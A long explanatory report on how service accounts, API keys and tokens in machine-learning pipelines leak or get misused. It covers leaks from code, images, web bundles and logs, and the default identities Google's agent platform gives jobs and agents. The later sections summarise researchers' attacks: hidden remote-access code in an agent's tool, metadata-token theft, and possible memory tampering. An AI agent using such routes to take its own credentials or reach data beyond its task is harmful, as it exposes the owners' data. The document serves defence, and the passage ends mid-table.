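# Service accounts, keys and other non-human identities in machine-learning pipelines: how they are compromised and how the damage is limited

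## Machine identities and the stages of a machine-learning pipeline

A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses to prove what it is and gain access to something. A nightly backup program has one, and so does a website that reads from a database. Machine-learning systems use many, because people do few of the steps by hand once a model is in regular use. Separate programs collect data, train the model, store it, put it into service and send it questions. Each program has to log in somewhere, and an attacker who steals its credential can do whatever the program could do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, now extends its warnings about identity to the accounts that "wire up data pipelines, model training, and inference" (inference means running a trained model).

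A program must pass two checks before it can use a resource. Authentication establishes which identity is making the request, and the program passes it by presenting a credential, such as a key, token, password or certificate. Authorisation determines whether that identity may perform the requested action. Cloud platforms handle authorisation with permissions, each covering one kind of action on one kind of resource. Administrators usually bundle permissions into a role and grant the role to an account. A stolen credential is often enough to pass authentication, and what the thief can do then depends on the account's role.

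### One model in five stages

Suppose a small delivery company wants a model that flags urgent customer complaints. The permissions in this example are real ones from Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the Google Cloud service formerly called Vertex AI.

In the first stage, ingestion, a nightly program copies the day's complaints from the company's ticketing system and imports them into Google's cloud as a dataset. The program runs under a service account that the company created for it, and on Google's side it uses the permission `aiplatform.datasets.import`. The ticketing system belongs to another firm and does not accept Google accounts, so there the program presents an API key, a fixed string that gives access to anyone who holds it until someone cancels it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), a paper on connecting AI tools to business software, lists ticketing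 platforms among the systems that take this kind of static key.

If the company had not created an account, the program could have run under a default service account, which Google creates automatically when a customer enables certain services. Depending on the customer's settings, that account may also automatically receive the broad Editor role. Google Cloud strongly recommends turning off the automatic grant, and has blocked it by default for organisations created after May 3, 2024.

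Training involves two identities. A scheduling program starts a job on the platform using its own service account, which needs the `aiplatform.customJobs.create` permission. The training code then runs in a container (a package of code and the libraries it depends on) under a different identity. According to Google Cloud, the default is the Custom Code Service Agent. A service agent is a service account that the cloud provider creates and manages so that its service can access a customer's resources. It does not appear when the customer lists the project's service accounts.

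The training code has to read the complaints, so it needs a token for that service agent. It gets one from the metadata service, an address inside the cloud machine where running code can fetch the machine's credentials. Nobody has to store a key, but an intruder on the machine can make the same request as the training code. XM Cyber, a security firm, found that someone with full control of the main machine in a Google training cluster could collect the service agent's token this way.

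The company can replace the default by attaching its own service account to the job. Google suggests this for customers who want a job to have fewer permissions, or who want to limit each user's jobs to one table or storage bucket. The code in the container can then use everything the attached account can access, even if the task doesn't need it.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, works similarly, using an execution role that the caller names when starting a job. As Detection.FYI's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* describes, the notebook, training job or pipeline then runs as that role, so a caller who is allowed to start jobs and pass a powerful role to them can run code with more rights than their own. AWS's ready-made policies also grant broad access. By AWS's own account, an execution role with the full-access policy for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, can create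 storage buckets and list the contents of any bucket. For one data-preparation tool, AWS's *IAM permissions and execution roles* calls for a role that three separate services can assume.

Back at the delivery company, training has produced a file of model weights, and the next stage is registration. A build server, the machine that tests and packages each new version of the company's software, uploads the model to the model registry, the store from which the company versions and deploys its models. The permission is `aiplatform.models.upload`. The build server sits outside Google's cloud and has no Google metadata service to call, so an engineer has given it a key file for a service account. (Workload identity federation, which exchanges a signed statement of what a job is for a short-lived credential, would make the file unnecessary.)

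Deployment puts the registered model behind an endpoint, an address that accepts requests and returns predictions. A release program does this with `aiplatform.endpoints.deploy`. Again, the container runs under a different identity from the one that launched it. By default, this is a service account that the platform manages. It can read the model's files, and Google tells customers not to rely on it for anything more. Customers can give the container broader access only by attaching a different account.

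Finally, the company's customer-service website sends each new complaint to the endpoint, using the permission `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`. It presents a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. (A bound token would work only together with a private key held by the website.) Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* uses this permission to illustrate custom roles, since an account with that permission alone can call the endpoint but cannot control it. The platform's ready-made administrator role includes the same permission along with hundreds of others, among them exporting datasets and deleting models. A thief who steals the website's token could therefore export every complaint the company has collected if the website's account has the administrator role, but could only query the model if it has the custom role. Security engineers call the extent of that harm the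 blast radius.

Machine identities can be misused even when no credential has been stolen. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* describes a confused deputy problem, in which an entity without permission for an action gets a more privileged entity to perform it. Suppose a temporary worker at the delivery company is allowed to import datasets but not to open the bucket of payroll files. The worker requests an import from the payroll bucket. If the platform's service agent can read that bucket, and nothing checks whether the worker can, the payroll records are copied into a dataset that the worker can open. The audit log may not show who requested the import, since Google says that for service agents "it can be hard to tell" on whose behalf they acted. Some of its service agents now record the original requester in an extra field.

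### How these identities differ from human ones

A person who logs in can confirm the attempt on a phone, but the import program runs at night with nobody present, so its key is its only proof of identity. Dwayne McDaniel told ReversingLabs, "You can't multifactor-authenticate a workload in a Kubernetes cluster" (Kubernetes is software for running containers across many machines). *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* also separates people from machines, in that automated callers can't use login methods that require a person's consent, and machine login methods never carry a user's identity. The paper counts this as a protection because it stops an unattended program from passing itself off as a human. Even for people, Help Net Security notes, a second factor secures the login but doesn't control what a token can reach afterwards.

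When employees leave, the personnel department usually tells someone to close their accounts, but no such event marks the end of a program. More than half of organisations have no formal process for retiring non-human identities, according to The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), an article contributed by a security vendor. Banerjee (2026), in *We are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security*, reports asking in design reviews who owns a given service account and finding that in most organisations no one does. Banerjee gives the example of the Internet Archive, where credentials for its help-desk software sat for nearly two years before an attacker used them. At the delivery company, the engineer who wrote the import program may have moved on, and whoever finds the ticketing key later will hesitate to cancel it for fear of breaking something.

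Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found that 60% of enterprises had service accounts with administrator-level access and keys that nobody rotated (replaced on a schedule). Sysdig, which sells cloud monitoring, found risky human users in only 8% of enterprises and concluded that machine identities are 7.5 times as risky. The 60% figure is troubling, but the comparison is not valid because Sysdig judged human users by a different test, which covered second authentication factors and key rotation but not administrator rights.

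Machine learning adds some difficulties to those that any company with a lot of software faces. The most basic is that training jobs run arbitrary code. The website in the example makes one kind of request all day, but a training job runs whatever code a data scientist submits, plus dozens of third-party libraries. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that a credential issued to a running process "authenticates the container and not the content". It can prove that the job is the company's training job, but it can't guarantee what the code will do next.

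Training works better with more data, so companies pool records in large stores that many jobs can read, and one credential may give access to all of them. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's AI division left an access token in a public code repository, where it stayed active for over two years and gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data. Even the narrowest role in the pipeline, which can only request predictions, can be worth money to a thief, because models, especially large ones, are expensive to run and the account's owner pays for the computing.

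### The OWASP list

In 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, published a similar list of risks for non-human identities (NHIs). The contributors scored each risk on how easily an attacker could exploit it, how much damage it could do, how common it is and how hard it is to detect. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, lists their employers as Astrix Security, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca, all security companies. The contributors drew on breach data, industry reports and their own experience, so the ranking is best read as informed opinion.

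| Rank and risk | What goes wrong | At the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improper Offboarding | An identity outlives its purpose | The import program is gone but its key still works |
| 2. Secret Leakage | A credential ends up where others can read it | The ticketing key sits in the source code |
| 3. Vulnerable Third-Party NHI | Attackers breach a supplier that holds credentials | The firm hosting the build server loses its customers' keys |
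| 4. Insecure Authentication Methods | A service accepts an outdated login method | An old reporting tool logs in with a password that bypasses the second factor |
| 5. Overprivileged NHI | An identity has more permissions than it needs | The website holds the administrator role |
| 6. Insecure Cloud Deployment Configurations | Build and release systems contain fixed credentials or trust too many callers | Any project on the build server can upload a model |
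| 7. Long-Lived Secrets | A credential stays valid for months or years | The build server's key file has no expiry date |
| 8. Environment Isolation | Test identities reach live systems | A trial training job can overwrite the live model |
| 9. NHI Reuse | Several programs share one identity | Import, training and website use one service account |
| 10. Human Use of NHI | A person works under a program's identity | An engineer fixes a fault as the scheduler, and the log cannot show who did it |

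The entries overlap a good deal. A key that leaks, never expires and belongs to an account with too many permissions would count under three of them.

### Is the term new, or the thing?

Paul Fisher, in Admin By Request's *Non-Human Identity* (2026), asks whether vendors have rebranded a decades-old problem to create a market. Fisher argues that the new vocabulary describes keys in source code, service accounts that nobody retires and passwords in plain text. The industry has had names for these problems for twenty years and tools for at least fifteen, Fisher says, but companies failed to use the tools properly. Fisher also points out that Astrix, which sells products in this category, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 20% of organisations reported an incident involving a non-human identity. Fisher does not deny the breaches, but recommends dealing with people's standing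 administrator rights before service accounts. Admin By Request, Fisher's employer, sells tools for managing people's administrator rights.

The replies come mostly from the vendors being criticized. In *Top 5 Myths of Non-Human Identity Security* (2025), Apurva Davé, marketing chief at the security firm Aembit, had already called it a myth that a non-human identity is "just a service account in fancy clothes". Davé argues elsewhere that equating the two made sense when a typical enterprise had a few hundred service accounts on Windows and Linux machines. NHI Mgmt Group, an advisory firm in the field, adds that short-lived jobs, access across several clouds and AI agents do not fit a fixed directory entry. Banerjee, who also works for a vendor, goes furthest, arguing that these identities "are not accounts". Some credentials now exist for only seconds or minutes, too briefly for anyone to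 list and review them.

The delivery company's pipeline partly supports both views. Its ticketing key and its build server's key file pose the old problem, and Fisher's remedies (keep an inventory, rotate keys, scan for leaks, cut permissions, separate test from live systems) would deal with most of it. The token that a training job fetches from the metadata service is different because it will never appear in an inventory. But that token belongs to a service agent, which is an account with a role that an administrator can inspect. The credentials therefore seem to be newer than the accounts behind them.

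Most of the published surveys use "machine identity" for all non-human identities. IBM's *What is nonhuman identity?* reserves the term for devices and calls the broader use technically incorrect.

Those surveys also supply a statistic that opens many articles on the subject, the number of machine identities per human identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites an average of 20 from the analyst firm ESG and 144 from Entro Labs, up from 92 a year earlier. Cyber Daily gives 46. CyberArk's figure for 2025 was 82, according to iTnews' *CyberArk 2025 Identity Security Landscape Report*, and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) puts it at 109. Entro, CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks all sell identity security. Entro calculated its ratio by analysing 27 million identities, whereas Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 2,900 decision-makers, few of whom are likely to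 have counted their organisations' identities.

Sysdig announced in March 2025 that machine identities outnumber human ones by 40,000 times, but its report gives averages of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, or about 45 to one. The larger figure appears to be the difference between the two averages, not their ratio. Sysdig arrived at 35 to one after removing the 11% of organisations with extreme counts. The count of humans is also unreliable, because an employee with six Office applications can register as seven users on Microsoft's Azure. Fisher objects that such ratios count every identity as an equal risk, although an account that can only read a test system is far less dangerous than one that administers the whole network.

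## How keys leak from code, apps and websites

The delivery company's ticketing key works for anyone who holds it, so it is only as safe as its least protected copy. Copies multiply quickly. An engineer hard-codes the key, meaning they write it directly into the import program, to get the program running. A colleague then copies the program for a test, and a build tool packs the test version into a file that goes out to other machines. Many leaks need no break-in, because someone has published a file without noticing the key inside it, and anyone who looks can read it.

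### Source code and notebooks

Programmers usually keep code in a repository, a shared folder that records every change as a "commit". Anyone can read the commits in a public repository on GitHub, the largest host. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that public GitHub commits in 2025 contained 28.65 million new hard-coded "secrets" (credentials that have to stay private), 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek. GitGuardian's *AI secrets spread fast* adds that keys for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, leaked more than 130,000 times.

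GitGuardian sells secret detection, and its growth figures need some care. It added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so part of the 81% rise may come from recognising keys that it would earlier have classified as generic. Its two accounts also give different growth rates for leaked Brave Search keys, 1,255% in one and 135% in the other. The totals show that AI keys leak in large numbers, but the growth rates for single services don't look reliable.

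AI coding assistants seem to have made leaks more common for a while. In August 2025, commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant, leaked 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for developers working without an assistant. By December the rate had fallen to 13, which GitGuardian found matched the human rate.

Deleting a key in a later commit doesn't undo the leak, because the repository keeps the earlier version. In November 2025 the cloud-security vendor Wiz looked for leaked keys at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. It searched old commits, deleted copies of repositories, logs of automated jobs and the personal accounts of staff. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes verified leaks at 65% of the companies that had a GitHub presence. One of them had no public repositories, only 14 members whose accounts Wiz could search. At another,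 a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no reply. Wiz expected to find leaks and examined no comparison group, so the 65% is not evidence that AI companies are more careless than others.

Data scientists have an extra way to leak keys because they do much of their work in notebooks, files that save code together with whatever it printed. Someone who prints a key to check that it loaded may publish it with the notebook, even if the code reads the key from a safe place. Wiz found keys for LangSmith, the AI company LangChain's monitoring service, in the company's own notebooks, scripts and settings files. Some of those keys allowed their holder to manage LangChain's LangSmith organisation. LangChain fixed the problem promptly.

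More recently, keys have also leaked from settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. GitGuardian counted 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. It noted that popular setup guides tell users to type the key straight into the file.

### Container images

The delivery company's training code runs in a container, which starts from an image, a package of all the files it needs. Build tools assemble an image in layers. If one step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, the key remains in the earlier layer. Developers also build on each other's images and inherit their contents, including any keys.

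In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) searched for hard-coded tokens in public AI apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. Between September 2024 and December 2025 they collected the available code, images and descriptions of 972,546 apps. A secret scanner found 3,418 distinct tokens in 4,846 of the apps. Most were in source code, with 2,934 on Hugging Face and 197 on ModelScope. Images contained 357 on Hugging Face and 393 on Replicate. These four counts add up to more than 3,418, presumably because some tokens appeared in more than one place. The counts cover strings that the scanner recognised as tokens, and some may no longer work.

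The image of one app published by Replicate itself contained a token for the company's official Hugging Face account. Gu and colleagues found the same token in the images of 76 other apps.

Keys in images may also be more useful to a thief than keys in code. GitGuardian examined image stores and code servers that companies had left open to the internet by mistake. It found that 15% of 23,000 secrets in images worked, compared with 12% of 57,000 in code. Among cloud credentials, 60% of those in images worked, compared with 47% of those in code. GitGuardian attributes the difference to images being closer to live systems. Some credentials still worked after their owners had closed the open store.

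### Compiled website code

Part of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can read it. Before this code is published, a build tool usually combines its many scripts into one file, called a bundle. Even if a developer keeps a key in the server's settings and refers to it in the code only by name, the build tool may replace that name with the actual key. The published bundle then contains the key, although the repository does not.

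*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched for keys in the files that websites send to browsers. The study examined the landing pages of 9.3 million domains, using September 2025 records from HTTP Archive, a project that loads popular websites and stores every file it receives. An open-source scanner called TruffleHog picked out possible keys. For 14 services, the researchers then tested each possible key with a harmless request, such as asking which account it belonged to. They confirmed 1,748 live keys on 9,804 websites. Of these, 181 were OpenAI keys, which appeared on 256 sites.

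JavaScript files, which hold the code that browsers run, accounted for 84% of the exposures, and at least 62% of those were in bundles. Only 5% of exposures were in the page's initial HTML. Scanning the site's repository, or downloading the page without running its scripts, would have missed most of the keys.

TruffleHog had proposed about 2 million candidates, so only 0.09% were live. A scanner recognises a key by its shape, which many harmless strings share. TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub tokens accepts any 40 characters drawn from the digits and the letters a to f, so it also matches session numbers, tracking codes and file fingerprints. Telegram's format, a number followed by a colon and a longer string, is hard to mistake for anything else. A candidate can also be a real key that its owner has since cancelled. Demir and colleagues give this as the usual reason candidates are not live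 for services with distinctive formats, such as OpenAI and AWS.

| Service | Candidates | Live keys | Share live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | under 0.1% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | under 0.1% |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 18% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |

The 0.09% is therefore mostly a result of GitHub's loose pattern. Without GitHub and Cloudflare, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates worked, about one in five. Some live keys are more dangerous than others. The 119 GitHub tokens together gave access to 9,720 repositories, but one token reached 3,496 and some reached none.

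Forty site owners told the researchers how their keys had leaked, and eight of them blamed bundling. Web frameworks normally publish only settings whose names begin with a marker such as "PUBLIC", and one owner had put that marker on a private Cloudflare token by mistake. Another owner's site used an add-on that ignored the convention and published every setting. Several owners insisted that their keys were safe to publish, but learned in a follow-up that the keys allowed more than they had thought.

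The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for the full five years that the researchers checked. The researchers' emails reached 1,729 sites. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys fell by about half, from 1,405 to 706, and the number of exposed OpenAI keys fell by 71%. By contrast, only about 10% of keys in the historical records disappeared in the first month.

Removing a key from a page does not cancel it, though, so anyone who has already copied it can keep using it. The number of keys that still worked fell by only 26% over the same two weeks, from 1,175 to 865. Demir and colleagues checked again after 172 days and found 1,019 exposed keys, more than at the two-week mark. They attributed the increase to accidental re-exposure, because the number of working keys had meanwhile dropped to 660. An owner who deletes a key from the page but doesn't change the build process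 may well publish it again with the next release.

### Public keys that began to open Gemini

Google used to tell developers to put some keys on public pages. A website that shows a Google map includes an API key in its code, and for years that key did little more than identify the project to bill. In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that many of these keys could also call Gemini, Google's family of AI models. An unrestricted map key gained this access, without any warning from Google, if anyone on the team switched on the Gemini API in the same cloud project. A stranger who copied the key from the page could then read files that the project had uploaded to Gemini and run the model at the owner's expense.

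Leon works for the company that makes TruffleHog, so this too is a vendor's measurement. The scan covered the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with access to Gemini. That is probably an undercount, since Common Crawl does not run the pages' scripts. The keys' owners included banks, security firms and Google. One of Google's own keys had been on a product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

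Google and Leon at first disagreed about who was at fault. Google responded to the report in November 2025 by calling the behaviour intended, and its customers could indeed have restricted each key to one service. Leon objected that new keys were unrestricted by default and that they had gained powers after the developers published them, as Google's own instructions had told them to. In December, after seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug. Leon's argument seems right to me, because a developer cannot reasonably guard against a permission that did not exist when the key went public.

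Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that the Gemini API has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June 2026. Google is also replacing the old type of key with "auth keys", each of which belongs to a service account and works only with Gemini unless the owner changes that. Google set September 2026 as the date to start rejecting all keys of the old type. The change came too late for some customers, and one developer reported on Reddit that a thief had run up $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. An auth key is still a fixed string that a thief can copy, and Google tells developers to keep it out of browser code and call the API from their own server.

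### Hosted secret stores and application logs

The standard advice is to keep keys out of code and put them in a secret store, a protected list from which the platform passes each key to the program when it runs. On Hugging Face, 132,853 apps keep a total of 253,755 secrets this way, according to Gu and colleagues, which makes the store an obvious target.

On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its app-hosting service, and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets stored there. It did not say how many. The company cancelled the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed their owners, but the owners had to replace keys for other services themselves.

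Hugging Face also abolished tokens that belonged to whole organisations, which made later actions easier to trace. It added a key management service to protect stored secrets and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. It made fine-grained tokens, which an owner can limit to particular resources and actions, the default, and planned to retire the older tokens that granted general read or write access.

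Those measures protect the store, but the program still receives the key in readable form and may write it to its log, the record developers use to find faults. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing an app's log only to the app's developer, but Gu and colleagues found that any user could obtain the log of any public app. Replicate's logs were open to anyone who knew a random 26-character identifier, and ModelScope restricted its logs to administrators. Hugging Face blanked out its own tokens in logs but left other companies' keys readable.

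To estimate the damage, the team traced whether each app's code passed a stored secret to a command that writes to the log. This flagged 936 apps whose developers had followed the official guidance on secrets. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed a leak in 94, or 18.8%. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would leak. Most of the others logged only the first few characters of a key, or logged the key only when a call failed. I think apps in the second group could still leak their keys. The researchers confirmed no leaks on Replicate.

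The method also missed some leaks. The researchers checked 100 high-risk apps that it had not flagged and found two more. If the same 2% rate held across the 30,876 apps that both use secrets and write logs, it would have missed around 600, well above the estimated 176. The true number is probably below 600, because the 100 apps came from the riskiest group.

Apps can also leak their visitors' keys. Gu and colleagues identified 138 apps that log credentials their users type in, such as OpenAI keys. Hugging Face paid the team $2,369 for its reports, which also covered access tokens that still work after a change of owner. It fixed several of the problems, but the logs were still open when the team wrote its paper.

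### What secret scanning catches and misses

Secret scanners search files for strings that look like credentials. They work best on keys with a distinctive format and are most useful before the file becomes public. Since 29 February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked uploads containing a secret it recognises from reaching public repositories, unless the developer overrides the block. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) estimates that the block roughly halves the rate at which recognised credentials reach public code.

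It recognises more than 200 types from over 180 providers but still misses many. The company scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and tested what it found in July 2026. Of the 543,699 credentials that worked, 51.8% were in forms that GitHub does not block by default, such as the address and password of a database. Google's API keys are also exempt. Map keys and Gemini keys can begin with the same characters, so blocking one would stop developers from publishing the other. The largest group was 69,041 credentials for Google Cloud service accounts, a type that GitHub does block. The delivery company's build server uses a key file of this type.

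Half of the working credentials had been public for more than 784 days. That figure excludes cancelled keys, so it doesn't measure how long a typical leaked key lasts. GitGuardian has better evidence of this from retesting leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% of them still worked in January 2026.

Scanners can miss keys for new AI services because they can't look for a key format until someone adds it. GitGuardian says this delay is why so many DeepSeek keys got through. Wiz says traditional scanners often miss keys for services including Perplexity, Groq, NVIDIA and Weights & Biases, which tracks training runs. Even on Hugging Face, which runs TruffleHog over its users' code, Gu's team found thousands of tokens.

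Some credentials, such as custom passwords, have no standard format. A scanner can only flag likely ones by their randomness and the words around them, and often no provider exists that could confirm the match. GitGuardian argues that security teams who deal only with confirmed keys ignore 46% of the critical ones. That percentage is hard to assess because GitGuardian defines "critical" itself and sells tools for ranking unconfirmed keys. Even so, teams that deal only with confirmed keys do miss some critical ones. Demir's team needed confirmation to avoid sending false alarms to thousands of strangers, but a company that finds an odd string in its own code can ask the engineer who put it there.

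Scanners also miss keys in places they aren't set to search. In GitGuardian's data on companies' internal leaks, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools, often because someone had pasted a key there during an urgent repair. For websites, Demir and colleagues recommend scanning the finished bundle as well as the source, and stopping the release if a key turns up. This would catch most accidental leaks but might miss keys that are hidden on purpose. One developer told the researchers that the site scrambled its keys so that scanners would not flag them, and asked which version of the scrambling they had detected.

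## Identities that managed cloud platforms attach to jobs and agents

On a managed platform, a training job runs the customer's code on the cloud provider's machines and fetches a token from the metadata service. Secret scanners can't find this token because nobody writes it into a file, but anyone who can choose the job's code can have it fetch the token and send it elsewhere. The token often grants more access than that person's own account.

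### How permission to run code becomes access to data

Suppose the delivery company hires a trainee who may start training jobs but may not open the storage bucket that holds the payroll files. When the trainee submits a job, Google checks that the trainee's account has permission to create one. Google then starts a machine in a tenant project, which Google runs on the customer's behalf, and loads the trainee's code onto it. The code can fetch a token for a service agent that belongs to the company's own project. When the code uses the token to open the payroll bucket, Google checks only whether the service agent may read it, not whether the trainee may.

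Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of its Vertex AI access-control guide, noted in 2025 that a job's identity may be able to read all the project's files in Cloud Storage and all its tables in BigQuery.

A nightly training job has to keep working after the person who set it up has left, so it runs under its own identity instead of that person's login. This separation becomes a problem when the job's identity can access much more than the people who write its code can.

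Those people may also be innocent. If the trainee downloads a model or an agent from a public site and deploys it, whoever wrote it can get the same access without ever having an account at the company.

A request made with a service agent's stolen token succeeds only if both the agent's role and the token's scopes allow it. The scopes list the Google services that accept the token.

### Jobs and models in 2024

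*ModeLeak*, a 2024 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes an attack on Vertex AI that started from a single permission, `aiplatform.customJobs.create`. The researchers submitted a job that used their own container and ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. With that identity, they could list every service account in the project and access all its BigQuery tables. They could also create storage buckets and read, write to or delete any bucket in the project.

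The machine's startup script also pointed to private repositories where Google kept container images. The service agent's token let the researchers download images that their own account could not access. They couldn't tell what else the token would have let them access, because Google set permissions separately for each repository.

A deployed model ran under a different identity. A model on this platform comes with a container image that serves its predictions, and the researchers replaced this image with their own before importing the model. Once the model was deployed, their image ran inside the tenant project as a service account called custom-online-prediction. This account could only read, so the researchers failed when they tried to create, change or delete anything in the cluster, or to run commands in other containers.

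Read access was still enough to steal models. An intruder using the account could view other teams' deployments in the same project, download their images and copy the buckets that held their files. The files included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. An intruder could have taken a file that the owner could not download from Google's console, where the export button for a tuned language model was greyed out. All these models were in the researchers' own test project, and they reported no access to other customers' models.

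Unit 42, which did not describe the fixes, said Google had fixed both problems. After the fixes, custom training code still runs as the Custom Code Service Agent by default. The next set of findings also involved this service agent.

### A Viewer with control of the machine

Shparaga and Hasson of XM Cyber described two more routes in *Double Agent* (2026). One ran through Ray, an open-source library for spreading a computation over many machines. Google offers ready-made Ray clusters and attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node, the machine that directs the others. An account with only the platform's Viewer role could get full control of the head node and obtain the agent's token.

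The Viewer role includes `aiplatform.persistentResources.get` and `aiplatform.persistentResources.list`, permissions whose names suggest read-only access to a cluster. In Google's web console, they also gave users a link to an interactive command shell on the head node. The shell ran as root, the account with full control of the machine.

With the token, a Viewer could read and write storage buckets, BigQuery data and logs. In the researchers' tests, the token's scopes blocked it from issuing tokens for other service accounts or signing data in their name, although the Custom Code Service Agent's role permits both. Without that block, an intruder could move from one account to the next.

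The other route was through AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call, and a tool is ordinary code that looks something up or performs an action. Google hosted such agents on Agent Engine, since renamed Agent Runtime. The attack started from the permission `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update`, which lets its holder replace an existing agent's code. The researchers hid a remote-access program in a currency-conversion tool. It ran as soon as someone's question made the agent call the tool, and a legitimate user's question would also have triggered it.

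Updating an agent normally also requires access to a storage bucket, because the deployment software puts the new code in a bucket for the platform to pick up. But the platform accepted a public bucket from any account, so an attacker could supply the bucket and needed no permission to use the company's storage.

The compromised agent ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Its token gave read access to files in the project's storage buckets, every chat session, and the memories that agents keep from past conversations. At the delivery company, a contractor allowed only to repair a complaints agent's tools could have read everything customers had told it. The service agent can also change and delete memories, so an intruder could presumably plant false ones.

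### The identity that agents get by default

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed more of what the same service agent's token could access. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that revealed the machine's credentials. With those credentials, they could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Agents that use this default identity share its permissions, so an agent that answers questions about parcels can read as much as one that handles payroll.

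The token also worked inside Google's part of the platform. The researchers used it to download the images at the core of the agent service from private repositories that an ordinary user account could not open. It also revealed other restricted images that they had not known about. In the tenant project's buckets, they found deployment files that named internal Google projects and a restricted bucket.

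The researchers had no permission to open that restricted bucket. They also asked Google whether the service agent could alter the production images from which agents start. Google replied that controls no one can override prevent this, but the researchers did not test that claim. This barrier matters more than the ones that failed, because a tampered image could have reached other customers.

The token's default scopes, which customers could not edit, could extend to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Only the lack of a matching permission kept the token out of these services. On the Ray cluster, by contrast, the role would have allowed the damage, but the scopes prevented it.

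An administrator can remove a single barrier by accident. If they share a Drive folder with the service agent so that an AI agent can read it, the scopes will not stop hostile code from reading it too. Such sharing is plausible, since Google Cloud tells customers whose BigQuery tables draw on Google Sheets to share the spreadsheet with another of its service agents.

One of the deployment files contained the agent's code in Python's pickle format. Loading a pickle file can run any code hidden in it, so someone who altered this one might gain lasting control of the agent. Unit 42 raised this concern but did not test it.

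The researchers deployed the agent in their own project, so being able to read its buckets does not show that anyone gained rights they had lacked. Shparaga and Hasson provide that evidence. They reduced the permissions needed for an update to a minimum and found that the service agent had additional ones. Together, the two reports make a strong case that anyone who could change an agent could also read the project's files.

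### Google's replies and what has changed since

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that its services were "working as intended" but forwarded their report to the product team, which would decide whether to fix anything. In the meantime, the researchers advised customers to check who has the Viewer role and to limit who has permission to update agents.

Google responded more fully to Unit 42. It revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses, and advised customers to run each agent under a service account of their own. It has also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

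Google Cloud now states in its description of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's default role that the permission to create an agent "implies read access" to the storage objects in the customer's project. In July 2026 the role could still list and read every bucket. It could also deploy and delete prediction endpoints and, judging by the permission's name, fetch tokens for reading linked code repositories.

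The biggest change is a new kind of identity that belongs to a single agent. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* still recommended these identities only for test environments. A Google-managed policy began protecting their credentials by default on 12 December, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Builder release notes*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* date their general availability to 22 April 2026, the day Vertex AI was renamed.

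Unlike a service account, an agent identity can't be impersonated by other accounts or given long-lived keys, according to Google Cloud's *agent identity* overview. Each agent receives a certificate that is valid for 24 hours and that Google renews. The agent's tokens for Google services are bound to that certificate, and a program that presents one from anywhere else gets an error, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Customers can switch this protection off, for instance so that agents can share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

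Binding would stop a thief from using a stolen token on another computer, but hostile code could still use the token on the agent's own machine. The customer depends on the identity's narrow permissions to limit what that code can do. By default, the identity can write logs, call models and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes (isolated spaces for running code). It can't read any storage bucket until someone grants it access.

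However, customers have to choose this identity themselves. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* labelled it "Recommended", but agents still ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent by default. By 23 November, Google Cloud had not announced any change to that default or to the shell on Ray clusters.

| | Default service agent | Customer's own service account | Agent identity |
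|---|---|---|---|
| How an agent gets it | Automatically | The developer names it at deployment | The developer requests it at deployment |
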